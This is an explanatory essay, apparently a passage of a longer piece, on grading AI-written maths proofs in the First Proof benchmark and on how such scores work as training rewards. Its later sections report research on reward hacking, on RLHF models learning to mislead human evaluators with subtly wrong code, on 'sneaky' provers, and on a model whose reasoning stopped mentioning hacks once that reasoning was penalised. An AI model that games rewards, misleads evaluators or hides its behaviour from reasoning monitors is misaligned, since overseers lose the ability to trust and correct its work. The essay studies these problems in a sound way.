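The first two verdicts counted as passes. Some referees were unsure how to distinguish minor from major revisions, so the organisers told them to treat a mathematical gap as minor only if they were confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to review the fix. The organisers also ruled that a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution could not fall below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. Correctness therefore determined whether a solution passed, and presentation affected only which of the two passing grades it received.

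Two of the passes show how much this floor matters. The UCLA harness's solution to Problem 7 was far too long and used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. Its referees agreed that it fell short of publication standards, but the argument was correct, so it passed with minor revisions. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected the solution immediately if a person had submitted it. This solution also passed with minor revisions, and a construction in its second half surprised and impressed the referees.

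The verdicts alone do not distinguish these solutions from ChatGPT's answer to Problem 1. That answer also received "minor revisions", because of missing citations, but the referees considered its writing perhaps slightly better than that of a typical human solution. The published results therefore mark whether each request for minor revisions concerned citations or a mathematical error.

The referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions. If adequate references had been a condition of passing, at most six of the 39 solutions would have passed, and the pass rate would have dropped from 44% to 15% or less. First Proof's rule, which lets a solution pass without adequate references, is better for finding out whether AI systems can solve research problems, but a journal editor would need the stricter rule.

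The floor applies only to comprehensible solutions. This limit is sensible because nobody can confirm that an incomprehensible proof is correct. Some teachers set a similar limit. UMass Lowell's *Proof Evaluation Rubric* (2021) gives its lowest level for mathematical correctness to answers with no explanation and to work whose style makes it very difficult to check.

The verdicts also leave the order of the systems open to argument.

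| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton harness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT each produced passing solutions to five problems. Castelvecchi places the UCLA harness second, but ChatGPT had one more flawless solution and cost about a fortieth as much. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted its run, so its result may be poor evidence of how well its method works.

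### The third batch gave separate scores

The next round, in October 2026, used a different system. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), roughly 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1. Declining to answer scored zero, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. These details come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which describes a harness called Ansatz.

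ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, an academic harness called MerLean solved four, and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Humanize, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

The separate scores add a good deal of information to these totals. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Even ProofCouncil's exposition was weak, with a third of its solutions getting a negative average score. We can tell from the totals only that one to four of GPT-6 Astra's solutions, and six or seven of ProofCouncil's, were both correct and adequately cited. First Proof publishes the scores for every problem, so readers can find the exact numbers and apply their own standard.

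The headline count of correct solutions loses some information because it treats a wrong answer and no answer alike. First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one, and Siege declined five problems. Suppose that a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0, and that MerLean submitted all ten solutions. MerLean would then total −2 and Siege 1, although MerLean leads by four to three on the count.

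First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each gave two more correct answers than in the second batch. The comparison is rough because the problems, the underlying models and the standard for passing had all changed.

Ansatz also solved nine of the third-batch problems by its developers' count, after they lifted its time limit on two of them. But a language model graded Ansatz by comparing the statements Ansatz had established with the published answers, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* notes that this was not a review of the proofs. Expert referees checked ProofCouncil's arguments. The two scores therefore measure different things, and listing them side by side in a table would be misleading.

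### The case for a single score

A decision usually needs one ranking. A company has to choose which system to buy, and a maintainer has to decide whether to merge a change. If the evaluator doesn't combine the three scores, somebody else will, perhaps by glancing at them and picking whichever option looks best. A published formula at least lets other people see the weights and object to them.

This argument is persuasive when the evaluator knows who will use the result and what for. It is weaker for a public benchmark, because the readers include both the programmer and the person who can't check the answer, and those two should choose different systems from the same data.

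A second argument is that experts notice things that a list of criteria leaves out. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rubric:

- A *holistic* rubric gives one overall judgement.
- An *analytic* rubric scores several qualities separately.
- An *atomic* rubric breaks the task into yes-or-no statements.

An overall judgement is too coarse to show what a model needs to improve, but adding up separate scores doesn't necessarily give a better measure of the whole. The Remote Labor Index dropped detailed rubrics because the rubrics missed some unprofessional work, and GDPval's experts also judged whole products.

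The second-batch reports describe a submission to Problem 4 that stated a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain it. The rest of the argument followed trivially. A rubric that gave points for a stated strategy, valid deductions and a clear conclusion might have awarded most of those points, but all three referees saw that the submission proved nothing. Missing diagrams also mattered to the referees of the geometry and topology problems, but a general list of criteria for proofs might not mention diagrams.

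An overall judgement depends on who makes it, however. Two experts can give the same verdict for different reasons, or different verdicts because one cares more about style. The referees of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 disagreed about whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. Both verdicts count as failures, so the disagreement did not change the pass count. Giving a written reason with each overall verdict helps readers see why referees disagree.

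The third argument concerns cost and noise. Expert grading is slow and expensive. In First Proof's first, informal batch, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* (2026). Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". In the second batch, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution.

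But most of that time goes into reading and checking the mathematics. By then, a referee already has an opinion about the writing and citations, so giving two more scores takes only a few minutes. The third batch is some evidence for this, since First Proof collected three scores from about the same number of referees in another two-day meeting, with five systems instead of four. Splitting adds more work when each criterion needs its own specialist or its own call to an LLM judge.

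Whether splitting adds noise depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. If the grading errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel in a weighted average, which may then be less noisy than one overall verdict. If a halo effect makes the errors correlated, less of the error cancels. A gate increases the noise because a single grading error can remove all the credit. A conditional score can also increase it because it relies on fewer items.

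### When is one score enough?

Accuracy is enough when the recipient will use only the answer, invalid outputs count as failures, and the answer key is reliable. It can also serve as a proxy for sound reasoning when strong models attempt textbook problems, if someone checks a sample from time to time.

A single verdict is also enough when it is the decision the evaluator wants to predict. To predict whether maintainers will merge a change, asking them, as METR did, is more direct than asking about five aspects of the code and guessing how maintainers would weigh them. Writing a short reason for each refusal takes little time and shows what to fix.

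One score is also enough to choose a system if every reasonable way of combining the verdicts picks the same winner. For weighted averages, this is certain if one system is at least as good on every criterion. Otherwise, the evaluator can vary the weights over the range that users might defend to see whether the winner changes. If users might defend any weight on correctness from 0.4 to 0.9, anyone choosing between A and B needs to know more than a single score, because A's lead disappears at 0.625.

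A single score is also not enough for someone trying to improve a system, because A needs more right answers, while B needs better explanations and fewer invalid outputs.

An evaluator who publishes one headline score can also report the five counts from the first table for each system. The counts fit on one line, and readers can calculate every score in this example from them. A reader who values a well-explained wrong answer differently from the evaluator can then recalculate the ranking without regrading anything. Comparing explanations on shared items would also require the results for each item.

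## What happens when models are trained on these scores?

Developers can use these scores to train a model to produce outputs that score higher. Flaws in the scoring then do more damage than they would in evaluation alone, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including bad methods that happen to work and mistakes that the grader misses.

### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs for the same task and a grader scores each one. The training software then adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A score with this job is a *reward*. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each output against the others in its group:

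(reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive result makes that kind of output more likely, and a negative one less likely. Suppose the group is the four answers to 16/64: A divides by 16, B strikes out the sixes, C makes a mistake and ends with 1/8, and D's working is correct but has no last line. The table shows how strongly training would push the probability of each answer up or down under three rewards. Format, answer and reasoning are worth one point each, and reasoning earns its point only if every step is true.

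| Output | Answer only | Sum of format, answer and reasoning | One point only if all three pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| B | +1.00 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| C | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| D | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

With the answer-only reward, training strengthens B's digit trick as much as A's division. Summing the scores reduces the push towards B but doesn't reverse it. The gate in the last column reverses it, but on a hard question where none of the four outputs passes every check, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing.

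*Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used all three kinds of reward to train a model to notice false premises in questions about images, such as a question about who is boarding the blue bus when the bus in the photo is red. The format reward checks that the output has the required structure, including a separate block of reasoning, and the answer reward checks the final answer. For the reasoning reward, an LLM judge assesses whether the reasoning is coherent and relevant and whether it supports the answer. The researchers added this reward because a model could otherwise earn full reward with reasoning that was flawed or even contradicted its conclusion.

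The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on example answers and then applied the three rewards. Its score for recognising false premises rose from 75.9 to 79.5. They did not train a version without the reasoning reward, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed. They also didn't report whether the model's reasoning became sounder, which was the purpose of that reward.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps in 2022

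Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, did measure the reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. To reward right answers, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, kept those that ended in the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle. People then checked solutions with right answers for wrong steps. These solutions, which the paper calls traces, were also the only explanation a reader would get.

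| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers, with five worked examples in the prompt | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reward for right answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation, then reward for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then reward from a grader that had learned from final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

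The first two models gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the first used bad steps to reach right answers much more often. In one solution, chosen as a bad example, the model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number, 12, so a reward based only on the answer would give that solution full marks.

The second model imitated complete solutions and received no reward for individual steps, so the first two rows compare rewarding answers with imitating good solutions. The fourth model was rewarded for its steps and did far better on both measures. However, it also used a learned grader to pick the best of its 96 attempts at each test problem, while the first three models took a majority vote. When the third model used a learned grader in the same way, its figures were 14.2% and 3.7%. Most of the improvement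 in reasoning therefore seems to come from good examples and a good learned grader, and little from rewarding steps.

The last row is more surprising because that grader was trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, without any labels for the steps. Yet its predictions agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a good step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step is more likely to lead to a good result.

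The percentages for bad steps are also noisy. Two people checked each solution, and the 19.8% is the average of their results. Both found a wrong step in 7.9% of the solutions, while at least one did in 31.7%. For the model that imitated human solutions, the corresponding figures were 4.8% and 18.0%.

### Rewarding a grade for the whole proof

Rewarding correct answers can't train a model to prove theorems, because a proof problem may have no answer to check apart from the proof itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead used a proof grader to provide the reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Experts scored a set of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a language model to list the problems in a proof and predict its score.

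At first, the researchers rewarded this grader mainly for predicting the right score. If a proof deserved 0, the grader could earn full reward by scoring it 0 and inventing a flaw. The researchers then added a second grader to check whether the flaws exist and justify the score. The second grader's average quality rating for the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores remained as accurate as before. Because the second grader also supplied the reward, its ratings are weaker evidence than a fresh set of expert ratings would have been.

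The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score).

The format term is 1 or 0, and a response that scores 0 on it gets no reward. The self-assessment earns credit for predicting the proof's score and for accurately describing the proof's flaws. If the graders make no mistakes, the rewards are as follows.

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
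|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Accurately gives itself 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | Accurately gives itself 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fatal flaw | Accurately gives itself 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Gives itself 1 | 0 |
| Any, in the wrong format | Any | 0 |

A model therefore receives a higher reward for admitting that its proof failed than for falsely claiming the proof is correct. This matters because the models that took the 2025 USAMO nearly always claimed success. Shao and colleagues had seen the same problem when they asked a model to write and assess a proof in a single response.

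In the competition tests, human experts judged the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 attempts, graded each one 64 times, and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds. The results show that a model can learn to write sound proofs when it is rewarded with another model's grades. But the study has no matching model trained on final answers alone, so it's unclear how much of the success came from the reward and how much from the extra attempts.

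### Right answers that people struggle to check

A sound solution can still be hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get right answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with those from before training, especially on questions that the model often got wrong.

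The researchers then trained the model to be easy to check as well, using a game between two models. The *prover* writes solutions, and the *verifier*, which is usually much smaller, scores how likely each solution is to be right. A prompt gives the prover one of two roles. In both roles it has to write a solution that the verifier accepts, but the solution must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

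Each round starts by training a verifier on right and wrong solutions, including those that provers wrote in earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the new verifier. Tricks that worked in one round become training examples for the next verifier, so the prover has to find subtler mistakes when it plays the sneaky role. When it plays the helpful role, it has to write solutions that the stricter verifier will still accept.

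The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score is above or below the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 0.8 above average | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong answer, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Any answer, average or below | −1 | −1 |

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a gate, in which a solution earned the verifier's score only if its answer was right for the helpful role or wrong for the sneaky one, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A scoring rule that works for comparing finished models may therefore work poorly as a training reward.

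With the reward in the table, the helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as those from before training, and many more of them were right. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. The researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for right answers.

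The results also varied with the verifier's size. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to check, and when it was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable. The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If the effect is real, it fits the earlier point that clarity depends on the reader.

This is good evidence that training for answers alone can make solutions harder to check, at least on school problems under a tight time limit. It is less certain how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions that are easy to check. The answer-only model might have stayed readable if the researchers had stopped its training sooner. The prover also had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, and it might have lost less accuracy if it could have worked out the answer in hidden text first.

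The game also produces a prover that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions. These could be useful for testing graders, which requires examples with planted errors. Contractors seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to judge as the rounds went on, but this comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

### One model to solve, another to explain

Kim and Lee trained one model, the *solver*, only to get right answers. A second model, the *translator*, then rewrote the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier could check. In its main role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In a "sneaky" role, it was given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, but this is not faithfulness in the usual sense, because its argument may be completely different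 from the solver's.

They used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, for the solver and the translator, and tested them on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the accuracy could hardly have changed. These figures show that rewriting a solution need not reduce accuracy. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check, though they observed that the rewrites generally became shorter and more structured. The sneaky translator also needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

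The 22.3% probably exaggerates how much the ordinary game reduces accuracy. Kim and Lee point out that their version didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may have been another major cause of its low accuracy.

A translator also has to argue for the solver's answer when that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their mathematical proof that both roles are then trying to trick the verifier. The reward in their experiments didn't fully remove the incentive to make a reasonably convincing case for a wrong answer. A rewrite that kept a wrong answer lost 2 points if the verifier rated it no more convincing than the average rewrite of that solution, but at most about 1.7 if it was more convincing than average, because only four rewrites were compared. Protection for the reader therefore depended on the verifier.

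### Rewarding what persuades

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. They continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. This took longer in later rounds, as the verifiers learned from earlier failures, and with some of the larger verifiers the prover's accuracy eventually stopped falling below 20% even in a long training run. But in the pilot study, people's accuracy in judging solutions from this kind of training did not improve significantly.

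People can also be the weak verifier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgements of a model's outputs, usually through a second model trained to predict those judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared evaluators' verdicts with the true answers before and after this training. Evaluators approved more of the outputs after training, but the model was no more accurate.

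Suppose, for example, that a model writes 100 programs, of which 50 are right. Evaluators accept 45 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is 60%. After training, 50 programs are still right and evaluators still accept 45 of them, but they now accept 25 of the wrong ones. The approval rate has risen to 70%, while the evaluators' accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%. A developer who looked only at approval would think the model had improved.

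On the programming task in the study, the model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed all the tests the evaluators had designed. Its programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. For example, a program that finds the middle value of a list might work for lists with an odd number of items and fail for the rest. An evaluator who tried only odd-length lists would accept it, and if the code was hard to read, they probably wouldn't find the fault by reading it.

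Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods and did not intend to make the model misleading, whereas some earlier work had used fragile rewards designed to be exploited. They also conclude that a method's success in detecting models built to mislead is a poor test of whether it can detect misleading behavior that nobody intended.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Penalties can also teach a model to hide a fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected results. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*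 (2026).

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming much rarer, although the solutions suggested that it was becoming more common. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. The number that the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks but used far fewer of the telltale words, so a monitor that searched for those words would have been especially misleading.

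In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

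The false-premise recipe also rewards the model's written reasoning for being coherent and supporting the answer. This gives the model no particular topic to avoid, but a trace that mentions a guess or a doubt may score lower than a tidy one, which could make the model's traces less informative. Li, Fang and colleagues did not test for this.

### Which scores make safer rewards?

Validity is one of the safer rewards, because a program can check it and a model can't pass by being persuasive. It works better as a requirement for earning points than as a source of them, because a model that earns points for format alone could learn to fill the answer field with a placeholder.

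Correctness is also fairly safe to train on if the answer key or tests are reliable and the answers are hard to guess. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of them exists. True-or-false questions are a bad choice because their answers are easy to guess. Software tests are better, but many changes that maintainers consider broken still pass them, and training on those tests would reinforce the same faults.

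Soundness can work as a reward when the grader has to justify its verdicts and the justifications are themselves checked. DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence. Ratings of clarity, persuasiveness or overall approval are much riskier as the only reward, but they are safer when combined with a reward for right answers and a verifier that is repeatedly retrained on the model's latest misleading answers, as in the prover-verifier games.

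Faithfulness scores, and any other measures of what a developer hopes to learn from a reasoning trace, are better used for measurement than for training. If training rewards a model for admitting that a hint influenced it, the model may learn to produce admissions whether or not they are true. If training penalizes mentions of hacking, a trace without them could mean that the model has stopped hacking or that it has stopped mentioning it. The direct evidence for this comes mainly from one small run, but a developer who trains on traces may lose the easiest way to find out that something has gone wrong.

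Even a good reward becomes a less reliable measure of a model once the model has trained on it. Developers therefore need some graders that aren't used in training, such as the experts who judged DeepSeekMath-V2's competition proofs.

The main objection to keeping explanation quality out of training is that explanations may stay poor or get worse. Kirchner and colleagues' answer-only model is a clear example, since its reward did not discourage unintelligible solutions. People who have to check a model's work need solutions they can understand.

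A reasonable compromise is to reward the finished explanation and not the trace. The explanation would be rewarded for being sound and easy to check, but only if the answer is correct. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training a separate model to write the explanation, partly because pressure on a model's trace could encourage it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee's translator is an early version of this idea. If one model writes both texts, rewarding the explanation might still change how it writes the trace. A separate model avoids this problem, but its explanation is even weaker evidence of how the solver reached the answer. Such an explanation can help a reader check a proof or a calculation, but anyone investigating the solver's behaviour would still need its original trace.
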